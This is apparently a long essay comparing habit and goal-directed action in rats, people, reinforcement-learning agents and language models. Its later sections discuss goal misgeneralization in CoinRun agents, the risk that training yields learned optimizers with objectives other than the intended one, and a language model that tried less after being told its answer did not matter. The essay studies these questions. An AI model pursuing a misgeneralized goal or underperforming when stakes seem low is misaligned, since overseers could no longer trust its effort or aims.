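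In another of their experiments, the rats had already formed a habit and learned to dislike the pellets. Just before the test, some rats unexpectedly got half an hour with a different food in their home cages, and these rats pressed less for the disliked pellets. They had learned nothing new about the lever since their training, so they must have known all along that pressing produced those pellets. A full stomach doesn't explain the result, because it would also have reduced pressing among rats that still liked the pellets.

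Bouton describes a similar effect from changing the surroundings. Rats had a little training in one box and then much more in another that looked, smelled and felt different. Pressing the lever became a habit in the second box, but it was goal-directed again when the rats were back in the first. In another experiment, it was also goal-directed in a box where the rats had never pressed a lever. Bouton concludes that habit suppresses the older, goal-directed way of acting in the place where the habit formed, but doesn't erase it.

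This supports the suggestion that long-standing habits last because people's surroundings stay the same, not because character sets like plaster. But most of this evidence comes from one laboratory, whose head wrote the review, and the rats had practised for weeks rather than years. Bouton suggests that surprising food may have its effect by drawing the rat's attention back to what it does to get food, but he calls this explanation speculative.

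Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, describe a similar change in a maze. A rat runs along a central track and turns left or right for food. The food is always on the left, always on the right, or on alternating sides, and the experimenters change the rule without warning. With experience, the rat takes nearly the same path every time. After the rule changes, its path varies again, and it hesitates at the turn, looking one way and then the other. Tolman called this vicarious trial and error. Once the rat learns the new rule, it settles into a fixed path again.

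This matches Dewey's view that people deliberate when their habits no longer fit together. But a fixed path doesn't prove that the rat is acting from habit. Mugan and colleagues point out that a rat would look much the same if it decided on a side and then ran a practised route to it.

### The same test on people

Researchers can make a food less attractive to people by letting them eat as much of it as they like. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which Valentin and colleagues did this after moderate training. People then chose the action that earned that food less often, as the rats with less training did.

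Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that longer practice made people's actions depend less on whether they still wanted the reward. They had 31 people press keys in a brain scanner. One abstract picture showed that a certain key could earn M&Ms, and another that a different key could earn corn chips. Sixteen people practised for one day and 15 for three days. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In a test without rewards, the people with one day's practice pressed less for that snack, while those with three days' practice kept pressing.

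For years this was the only published experiment in which more practice had made people's actions less sensitive to the outcome. Then *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to get the same effect, with a total of 304 people.

In the first experiment, Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the wire to one wrist. On average, the students pressed 74 per cent less for that wrist and 2 per cent less for the other, with no reliable difference between the two groups. In the second experiment, people avoided unpleasant noises. The most practised group, who had 96 trials with each signal, coped with the change about as well as people who had only four.

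The third experiment used imaginary coins. People learned which key to press for each of several symbols. They practised some symbols over three days, with 160 repetitions, and others in one day, with 32. They then heard that a stock market crash had made some coins costly to collect. Although they had only a second to respond to each symbol, they made about as many mistakes with the less practised symbols as with the more practised ones.

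The last two experiments copied Tricomi's, one in New York with 64 people and one in Amsterdam with 51. In New York, the three-day group pressed the keys 8,642 times on average during training, against 1,897 for the one-day group. In the test, the three-day group reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack by 0.40 presses a second, and the one-day group by 0.24. If habit had made the three-day group less flexible, they should have reduced their pressing by less than the one-day group. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, however. The Amsterdam results were similar.

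How often people heard the instructions may have affected the results. The instructions said that people could press as much or as little as they liked, and could stop if they didn't want any more of the snacks. Tricomi's volunteers heard this only on the first day, which was the day of the test for the one-day group but two days before it for the three-day group. The three-day group, who kept pressing, may have remembered the instructions less clearly. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instructions every day. They suspect that this made little difference, but nobody has ruled it out.

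They give several other reasons why their experiments might have failed. Three days may be too few, since Lally's volunteers took weeks or months to form habits. Rats that can choose between two responses during training remain goal-directed even after long practice, and three of the five experiments offered a choice. Tricomi's volunteers were in a noisy scanner, and stress may make people rely more on habit.

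### Did they still want the snack?

Two later groups, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of longer practice. Gera's group used a scanner, so the lack of one isn't enough to explain the earlier failures. Both groups noticed that most of their volunteers, including those who had practised for only one day, hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill. They suggested that the task produces habits so quickly that three days of practice can add nothing.

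Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew nobody would make them eat it right away. They could have been earning some for later, or pressing because they had nothing else to do.

To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds worth real money. After training, they told 107 students in Málaga that every further gold bar, or for some students every diamond, would cost them money. Of these students, 71 clearly pressed less for the costly item, and most of the other 36 also cut back somewhat. The 71 included a larger share of the students who had practised more (40 of 52) than of those who had trained for one day (31 of 55). This would be hard to explain if a single day were enough to make the habit as strong as it could get.

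Students who still rated the costly item as fairly pleasant tended to keep pressing for it. The researchers reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's groups and found the same pattern with snacks. The correlations were weak, at 0.32 for the money and 0.20 and 0.28 for the snacks, so most of the variation comes from something else. But they cast doubt on whether everyone who kept pressing had stopped wanting the result.

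Switching from snacks to money also has a drawback. A warning that gold now costs money gives people a strong reason to think about each press, so they might override a habit that would have appeared with snacks. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed related experiments in which a cue associated with a food makes people more likely to work for it. Mild devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill, left this tendency unchanged, but strong devaluation disrupted it. This could be because mild devaluation leaves people still wanting the food, or because people can suppress a habit when enough is at stake.

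Other researchers have had more success with new methods. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game that people played on their phones in everyday life. Longer training made players less sensitive to the outcome. Oddly, those who engaged most with the game, and so had the most practice and reward, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour. But the researchers excluded about half the participants from one experiment and 30 per cent from another, and they haven't yet shown that the task is related to habits outside the laboratory.

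Ach had claimed that people carry out specific intentions more reliably than vague ones. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes a modern test of this idea. People trained on a task for five days, then made a plan of the form "if I see this, I will do that". The plan disrupted the practised response but did not break people's smoking habits, which suggests that five days of laboratory training don't produce a habit as strong as one built over many years.

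### Too much habit or too little control

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking, even though they often know the acts are pointless. According to *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, Ann Graybiel and Scott Rauch proposed in 2000 that OCD is a disorder of habit learning. They based this on similarities between the brain regions that seemed to be involved in OCD and in habits.

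Claire Gillan and colleagues tested the idea with the task in which people press pedals to avoid shocks. When the experimenters disconnected one of the wires after three training trials with each signal, patients with OCD did as well as healthy people. After 30 more trials with each signal, the patients pressed more often than healthy people to avoid a shock that could no longer come. The patients seemed to form habits faster.

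But the test can't separate a strong habit from a weak ability to override it. Suppose that a habit prompts a needless press on 40 per cent of trials, and the person stops three-quarters of these presses in time. She then makes a needless press on 10 per cent of trials:

0.4 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1

If someone else does so on 20 per cent, their habit may be twice as strong (0.8 × 0.25), or it may be equally strong but they stop only half the presses (0.4 × 0.5). The difference between the groups after longer training fits either explanation, because after three trials there may be no habit to override.

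De Wit and colleagues, who include Gillan, now favour weak goal-directed control as the explanation. In another task, patients who made more slips knew less about which action produced which outcome, but their slips weren't related to how well they knew which response went with which cue. When Gillan and colleagues scanned patients during the shock task, those who kept pressing had unusually high activity in the caudate, a brain region that other studies link to goal-directed action, but no difference in the putamen, which studies link to habit. De Wit and colleagues add that if longer practice doesn't affect healthy people's results on these tests, the tests probably measure goal-directed control more than habit.

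I think that last argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Hardwick's results suggest that healthy people in de Wit's experiments may have had habits they overrode. Patients could have stronger habits as well as weaker control, and failing to find a difference in the putamen isn't good evidence that there is none. A person may also press because she isn't sure the wire is disconnected, in which case her action is goal-directed. Even the healthy students in de Wit's first experiment rated their confidence that the shock wouldn't come at only about 85 out of 100.

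### Automatic and still useful

The Amsterdam experiment is one of the few to examine both senses of "habit", acting with little attention and acting regardless of the outcome, in the same people. People who had practised for three days agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to" than people who had practised for one day. But they were just as ready to stop pressing for a snack they had eaten too much of. This suggests that an action can come to need less thought and still depend on its outcome, though the result is tentative because the groups' overall scores for automaticity didn't differ reliably.

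*Hierarchical Action Control* supports the view that habit and goal-directed control often work together rather than compete. James's man who decides to change his shirt is a good example. His fingers undo the buttons without further thought, but he may stop at once if he learns that dinner is cancelled.

So the early evidence that people could write, knit or play the piano while thinking about something else doesn't show whether they would have continued once there was no point. Stein's students, whose arms kept drawing circles after she let go, come closest to showing this, but the circles had no value for her to remove. The rat experiments did remove the outcome's value, but nobody measured how much attention Adams's overtrained rats were paying to the lever.

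## Reinforcement-learning agents: stored values, planning and misplaced goals

Outcome devaluation experiments showed that a rat's lever pressing can stop depending on the food it earns, but not how the rat chooses before or after that change. Several researchers found an explanation in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is a number that a programmer attaches to certain events, such as finishing a level of a game. Training gives the agent a policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. Later, researchers also borrowed from psychology and began to ask whether a trained agent acts from habit or for a goal.

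### A stored value and a forecast

Suppose an agent keeps one number, Q, for how good it is to press a lever. After each press it corrects the number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that followed the press, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves Q. If Q is 0.5, α is 0.1 and a pellet worth 1 arrives, Q rises to 0.55. If pellets follow 95 per cent of presses, Q eventually fluctuates around 0.95. Q contains no information about the reward being a pellet. Choosing actions by such stored values is called model-free control.

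In model-based control, the agent instead learns what each action leads to and works out the value when it has to choose:

Q(press) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given a press) × current value of the outcome

With the same pellets, this gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 again, so an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart.

The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the pellets worthless by pairing them with illness. When the lever comes back, the stored value is still 0.95, because the agent hasn't pressed since, but the forecast is now 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0, or 0. Pressing produces nothing in the test, so the stored value gradually falls, but no faster than it would for an agent that still values the pellets. Daw, Niv and Dayan (*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, 2005) proposed that habits are choices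 by stored value and that goal-directed actions are choices by forecast.

Studies of brain damage give evidence that rats have both habitual and deliberate control. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press a lever fairly normally, but even after long training their pressing still depends on whether they want the food. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex press whether or not they want the food, even after only moderate training. When one kind of control is missing, the other seems to take over.

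### Why long training changes the winner

Neither kind of control alone can explain Adams's result. A rat that used only stored values would ignore the illness after 100 presses as well as after 500, and a rat that used only forecasts would never ignore it. Some mechanism must therefore switch the rat from forecasts to stored values with practice. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and uses the more certain one.

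Forecasts are more certain at first because they make better use of experience. To get food, the rat must press the lever and then go to the food cup. A model-free agent moves the value of the first action towards the stored value of the next one. If α is 0.5 and all values start at 0, the first pellet raises the value of going to the cup to 0.5. The value of pressing the lever stays at 0, because going to the cup still had a value of 0 when the agent pressed. The lever's value rises to 0.25 after the second pellet and 0.5 after the third. A forecasting agent can use the first pellet to revalue both actions immediately.

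With practice, both estimates improve. But Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of a forecast adds some error that practice doesn't remove, perhaps because the brain can't follow every possible sequence of events. Stored values avoid this error because they only have to be looked up. In their simulations, stored values controlled the lever press after long training. Going to the food cup stayed goal-directed, since it is one step closer to the food and needs a shorter forecast. When the simulated animal had two actions that earned two different foods, it had less experience of each, so its stored values stayed uncertain and both actions remained goal-directed.

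This matches what rats do, although the evidence about the food cup is weak. In the experiment the researchers relied on, the effect was statistically significant only when they combined the results for healthy rats with those for two groups that had brain damage. A larger worry is the error they assume in forecasts. Without it, forecasts would always be at least as certain as stored values and no habit would form, yet it isn't obvious why a rat should find it hard to forecast two steps. The researchers could answer that a small error is enough, because their rule gives control to whichever estimate is even slightly more certain.

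They also predicted that an unexpected change in the task should favour forecasting, because it makes old experience less relevant. Bouton's rats later shifted toward forecasting, roughly as predicted, when pressing the lever produced an unexpected kind of pellet. But surprising food in the home cage had the same effect, even though the rats could learn nothing about the lever from it. The prediction would cover this result only if a surprise anywhere made a rat less sure of everything.

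On this theory, stored values and planning are two ways of pursuing the same reward, and stored values take over when they are likely to be more accurate. So a habit isn't a lapse of reason, and the man who takes out his latchkey at a friend's door is using a method that is usually right.

### Repetition without value

James had explained habit by repetition, with no mention of reward, and Watson had done the same for rats. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned this older view into a mathematical model in *Habits without values* (2019). In their model, a habit has a strength, H, that depends only on what the agent has done in a situation. Each time it takes the action,

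H ← H + α(1 − H)

and each time it does something else instead, H moves towards 0 in the same way. A repetition therefore closes a fixed fraction, α, of the gap between H and 1. If H starts at 0, then after n repetitions in a row

H = 1 − (1 − α)^n

With α at 0.01, H is 0.63 after 100 repetitions and 0.99 after 500. Adams's two groups of rats made the same numbers of presses, but the value of α here is only an illustration.

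The formula produces a curve of the same shape as the one Lally and colleagues fitted to their volunteers' daily scores. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, used a similar formula with separate rates for gain and loss, because they read Lally's data as showing that habits grow faster than they fade. They encouraged two groups, of 40 and 79 people, to brush their teeth twice a day, and tracked the brushing with motion sensors on the toothbrushes. Habit strength calculated from past brushing predicted later brushing better than people's own reports of their habits did. In the larger group, it also predicted better than a count of how often someone had brushed. This shows that the formula is useful, but the researchers didn't compare it with one based on reward.

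Outcome devaluation can't distinguish stored values from mere repetition, because both accounts predict that an overtrained rat will go on pressing for pellets that make it ill. Their predictions differ when the rewards change. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated an agent with two actions. For 1,000 trials, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and then the chances switched. The goal-directed part of the agent soon valued B more highly, but the habit favoured A until the agent had been choosing B fairly consistently. A stored value for A would have fallen as soon as the rewards stopped. The University of Warwick's *train the brain* describes a simulation in which digital rodents with little training switched to the lever that now gave the reward, while those with a lot of training stuck to the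 old one.

A habit of this kind can't start by itself, and without other influences on the agent it would never stop, because each repetition makes the next more likely. The model therefore needs a goal-directed part that first chooses the action and can later interrupt it. This fits James's account of how willed actions become habits.

Miller and colleagues also note that model-based and model-free calculations seem to involve largely the same brain regions, mostly ones that other experiments link to goal-directed action rather than habit. They conclude that both kinds of calculation may belong to goal-directed control and that habit is something else. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, modelling of people's choices also favoured repetition alone as the source of habit.

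Some earlier results are hard to reconcile with this view, since Thrailkill's rats and Lewin's students showed no habit after a great deal of repetition. A defender can say that the habit was there but the goal-directed part outweighed it. That would be as hard to test as Lewin's hidden readiness to act, unless the model sets the weight of each part beforehand, as the simulations do.

### A head start instead of a referee

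Both theories need something in the brain to decide between habit and goal, but there is little direct evidence for it. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, propose a model that doesn't need it. In their model, a preference for each possible action builds up over time until one reaches a threshold. The preference for a habitual action starts closer to the threshold, and the current value of the outcome affects how fast the preference grows.

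Suppose the threshold is 10 and there is no random variation. A rat no longer wants the pellets, so its preference for pressing the lever grows by only 0.5 per step, while its preference for resting starts at 0 and grows by 1.5 per step. Resting reaches the threshold in 7 steps. If habit starts pressing at 6, pressing needs 8 steps, so the rat rests. If more practice raises that starting value to 8, pressing needs only 4 steps, so the rat presses the lever even though it doesn't want the pellets.

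This also explains why practised actions are fast, which the theories with a referee leave out. It fits Hardwick's experiment too, in which people gave the old response mainly when they had to answer early. The model's simulations reproduce the rat results, but so did those of the earlier models. To choose between the models, researchers would need to fit them to both the choices and the response times of the same people.

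### The task with two steps

Since long practice rarely made people fail the devaluation test, many researchers turned to a different method, which Nathaniel Daw, Samuel Gershman and colleagues introduced in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). A person first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to screen X 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to screen Y, while B usually leads to Y. On the screen that appears, the person makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly.

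Trials in which someone chooses A, lands on Y against the odds, and wins help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. A model-free learner credits A and chooses it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of Y and favors B, which usually leads to Y. If X and Y were both valued at 0.5 and the win raises Y to 0.6, the expected value of A is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and that of B is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. A learner could also repeat its last choice out of habit, whether it won or not, as in the habit model in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*. People's choices looked like a mixture of model-free and model-based learning.

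Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan found a problem with this in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). Someone who has played versions of the task for long enough could learn to choose A after a win on X or a loss on Y, and B after a win on Y or a loss on X. Following these rules requires no forecast, yet the person would still switch to B after A unexpectedly led to Y and a win, as a planner would. The response to the previous trial's result can be as automatic as a typist's response to a letter. The rules stop working if A starts leading to Y, so an experimenter could test for planning by telling the person about such a change and watching the next choice.

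Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues showed that we also can't tell from an agent's training method whether it relies on stored values or plans. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), they used a model-free method to train a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one moment to the next, on a long series of related tasks. They then fixed the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and gave it the two-step task. The network still learned which choices were rewarded, through changes in its activity, and its choices looked model-based.

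So a network trained by a model-free method doesn't necessarily act in a model-free way. Akam's warning applies here too. The network had plenty of practice and could have learned a list of responses, so we can't tell from its choices alone whether it predicts anything.

Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, built a simulated robot whose habits and goal-directed actions come from the same policy network. The robot first learns from reward, while another part of the network learns to predict what the robot will see next. When the robot acts from habit, the policy receives a randomly drawn "intention"; when it pursues a goal, the robot searches for an intention whose predicted result matches the target scene. The two kinds of action can therefore share skills, just as James's man uses the same finger movements to change his shirt and to get ready for bed. But the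 researchers built in the prediction and the search, so the experiment doesn't show that reward alone would have produced them.

The devaluation test has a similar gap, because an agent can act for an outcome, and so pass the test, without planning. It may store how often it expects to reach each situation after an action, and multiply these expectations by what the situations are worth now. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe this method, called the successor representation, as lying between stored values and planning. If a press has usually led to pellets, the agent stores that fact as a number such as 0.95. When the pellets become worthless, it calculates 0.95 × 0 and stops pressing, without working through the steps. However, it would fail a test that changed what the lever delivers, because its stored expectation would be out of date until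 it relearned it.

### Running past the coin

For their 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The computer generates each level afresh, so an agent can't memorise a sequence of moves. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in other places, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran by the coin and on to the end of the level.

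The reward had come from the coin, but while the coin lay at the end of the level, an agent that headed for the end would have earned the same reward as one that headed for the coin. Nothing in the training therefore favoured heading for the coin. When the researchers varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, the failure became less common. The networks were small and had learned a single game, so the experiment matters more for the question it raised than as evidence about current systems.

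Langosco and colleagues called this pursuing the wrong goal, but it could also be a habit. The agents may have learned to move right and jump when something is in the way, without trying to reach any particular place. Their skill with obstacles doesn't rule this out, since Carpenter's absent-minded walker also steers round lamp-posts.

Both explanations predict that the agent will run past a moved coin, so moving the coin can't separate them. One could instead build levels with the end wall on the left and see whether the agent turns round, as it should if it aims for the wall rather than running right out of habit. A milder version would keep the end on the right but make the agent go back to the left for a while to reach it. In either test, a failure could just mean that the agent never learned to run left or doesn't recognise the wall in an unfamiliar place. The agent should first practise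 running left in levels without a wall.

A proper devaluation test is harder. Unlike a rat, a typical game-playing agent learns nothing once its training ends, so it can't find out that the end of the level has become worthless. Researchers would have to resume its training, place it next to the wall, penalise it for touching the wall, and then test it from the start of a level without further learning. Changing the network's weights can affect the agent's behaviour everywhere, so they would also need a comparison agent that received the same penalties for touching some other object. If only the first agent stopped running towards the wall from the start of the level, that would be good evidence that the wall had been its goal.

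The failure with the coin is also not a habit in the outcome sense. The coin never lost its value to the programmers, and the agent's behaviour may never have depended on it.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

Since behaviour can be ambiguous, some researchers have looked inside the networks. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Looking ahead helps because boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by a model-free method and found that it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move. That would be surprising if each position simply triggered a stored response.

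Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues examined a network of this kind in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained simple detectors to read from its internal activity where the player would go and where each box would be pushed. The detectors could recover whole routes before the network had carried them out, and these routes became more accurate during the extra computing time. They then altered the internal activity so that it represented a different route, and the network tended to follow that one. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the routes, because a detector can also pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use.

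The network seemed to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares until they met, although nobody had built a planning method or a model of the game into it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism and found that some of the network's connections encode how a move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can develop.

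Chess networks provide similar evidence. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network from the program Leela Chess Zero, choosing a move without the program's usual search, represents moves it may make two turns later. Diogo Cruz extended this work in 2025 and found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far ahead these traces reached depended heavily on the current position.

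These networks resemble Lashley's pianist, who has part of the passage ready before she starts, much more than James's chain. But planning a route is different from acting for a valued outcome. A drunkard may plan carefully how to get a drink he will regret. The Sokoban network changes its route if someone moves a target square. Nobody has shown that it would stop pushing boxes onto the squares if doing so no longer brought a reward, and with fixed weights it could not learn that the reward had gone.

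### Tendencies or search

Researchers who worry about the goals of future AI systems have described what training produces in two rather different ways. Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues gave one description in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They called a trained system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designers did the searching. They thought training might produce an optimizer because, in a varied world, one general search method can replace a huge number of separate responses. Its objective might then differ from the one the programmers were rewarding.

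Quintin Pope and Alex Turner described the other in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They begin with a baby who gets some juice and enjoys it. This strengthens whatever in his brain led to the juice, so that later he reaches for a juice pouch when he sees one in front of him. As he learns more about the world, the tendency becomes more sophisticated, and he may go into the next room for juice he can't see. Pope and Turner call each such tendency a shard. A person has many, and the situation determines which are active and how strongly. Turner applied this to AI in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), where he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, and that this alone doesn't make the agent seek reward. Thorndike had said much the same about his cats and their food.

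If the first picture is right, the CoinRun agent searches for a way to the end of the level, whereas the second picture gives it only a tendency to go right that is active in nearly every scene. A maze-solving agent from the same experiments provides some support for the second picture. During training its reward, a piece of cheese, was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) and found eleven places in it that tracked the cheese. They could partly steer the agent to squares they chose by altering the activity in those places. They concluded that the agent had several goals that depended on the situation.

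A defender of learned search can reply that a maze of this size doesn't need much search, but harder tasks do. The Sokoban results support this reply, since a model-free method did produce something that looks like search. But Pope and Turner never denied that trained systems can plan. They could say that a shard uses planning, as the older child uses his knowledge of the house to get juice. The disagreement is then about whether one objective governs the planning in every situation or different objectives govern it in different situations.

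That could be tested, at least in principle. If a single objective drives the agent's behaviour, altering how the network represents it should change what the agent does everywhere. If many tendencies drive it, researchers should be able to remove one and leave most of the others intact. Neither result would settle the question for all systems, since training may produce scattered tendencies in one network and a unified search in another. An agent with many tendencies would fit Dewey's view that deliberation happens among habits, with no separate will controlling them. But Dewey's habits could conflict and be reorganised while the person was using them. A network with fixed weights can't change its tendencies in that way, though different ones may be active at different times.

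### Networks that stop learning

Some networks become worse at replacing old tendencies with new ones as training continues. Evgenii Nikishin, Max Schwarzer and colleagues described the effect of early experience in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They overtrained an agent by updating it 100,000 times on its first 100 steps in a simulated world, and it never properly recovered during the normal training that followed. In other experiments, they found that a fresh agent could learn well from the experience a struggling agent had collected, so the problem was in the network rather than the data. Periodically resetting the network's last layers to random values, while keeping its record of past experience, usually improved the agent in the end.

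*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, describes a slower decline. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as pictures of two kinds of animal. With some settings, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the two-thousandth, although the tasks hadn't become harder. By then it did about as well as a much simpler system that can only add up weighted features of the picture. Dohare and colleagues prevented most of the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least-used units.

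Networks seem to lose their ability to learn for more than one reason. Clare Lyle and colleagues argued in 2024 that several independent mechanisms contribute, so treating one alone isn't enough. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), Amir Joudaki and colleagues analysed two of them mathematically: some units stop responding to training, and others become copies of one another. The researchers suggest that the tendency towards simple internal representations, which helps a network when its task stays the same, makes it less able to learn when the task changes.

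A network permanently marked by early experience only partly resembles James's character that has "set like plaster". James used "plasticity" to mean both yielding to an influence and keeping the new form, while researchers on neural networks usually mean only the yielding. Set plaster is hard to change because it holds its shape, but a network that has lost plasticity may not have kept what it learned, since networks that learn one task after another also tend to lose the earlier ones. A stuck unit may do nothing at all, and it isn't a strong habit blocking a new one. Resetting units often restores a network's ability to learn, whereas nobody can restore an old soldier's youthful plasticity by resetting a few of his nerve cells.

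James also thought that a change of behaviour must leave a lasting change in the nerves. Wang's network is an exception. Its weights were fixed after training, so by the usual measure it had no plasticity left, yet it could still learn which choice was being rewarded and switch when the rewarded choice changed.

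## Language models: tests of whether their behaviour follows a goal

A language model learns first from text and only later, if at all, from the results of what it does. Developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, adjusting its weights slightly after each guess. They then train it further on examples of good answers, or reward some of its own answers so that similar ones become more likely. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, and each reply depends on those weights, the conversation so far and some randomness.

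In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A language model is harder to test this way because it has probably learned from textbooks that describe the experiment and its results. If the model keeps giving a response after the outcome has lost its value, it may have formed a habit, or it may be reproducing the behaviour described in the textbooks.

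In one experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about an ambush or a car accident, and lower again after reading a relaxation text. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) later asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the rise and the fall, and roughly how large each would be. GPT-4's answers may therefore have come from what it had learned about anxious people, and we can't tell from the experiment whether anything like anxiety was also present.

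### Building towers from blocks

A model may do a task badly because it lacks an ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They scored a model as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result if it fully used its abilities − result of random choices)

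In one task, the model had three to five imaginary blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several to get a good estimate. To find out how well the model could measure, the researchers had it estimate the height of a single block in a separate task. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

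Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers average 17, and the model's average 16.5. The model's score is its gain over random towers (1.5) divided by the builder's gain (2), or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

In the other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it only had to name the arrangement, and sometimes it had to build the towers while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The hardest version also required measuring.

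Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most scored below the full mark of 1, especially on tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and the models ranked in much the same order on every task. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building without doing so.

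This looks like someone hurrying through a routine, but it may instead happen because developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring the same block ten times. A low score shows that a model did not use an ability it has, but not whether the reason was habit or a competing goal.

A high score doesn't rule out habit in the outcome sense either, because the goal was always to build a good tower. The researchers came closest to changing that when they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter. It then did worse, as one would expect if its effort depended on the result. But many texts describe people who stop trying when nobody cares, so the model could have learned this response from its training data.

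To gauge persistence, Everitt and colleagues also counted how often models measured a block when measuring was the whole task. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, because writing something several times made them more likely to write it again. The researchers acknowledge that the count doesn't distinguish these loops from deliberate persistence. The loops resemble the circles that Stein's students kept drawing after she let go of the board.

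### Finding the way through a grid

The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun may have learned only to go right. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed tendencies like this in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model was given a grid of walls and open squares as text and had to reach a marked square one move at a time.

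The researchers made 300 grids and then altered them without making them harder. They mirrored each grid, rotated it 90 degrees, flipped it across a diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes reliably affected the model's performance. An agent that had only learned to go right, or to head for one corner, would have done much worse on many of the altered grids.

In another task, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three-quarters of its unnecessary moves took it towards the key.

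This is very like James's example of people who take out their latchkey at a friend's door. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the instructions explained what keys and doors were for, so the model might have misjudged whether it would need the key. Researchers could ask it beforehand whether the key is useful in this grid. If it said no and fetched the key anyway, habit would be a better explanation than a mistake.

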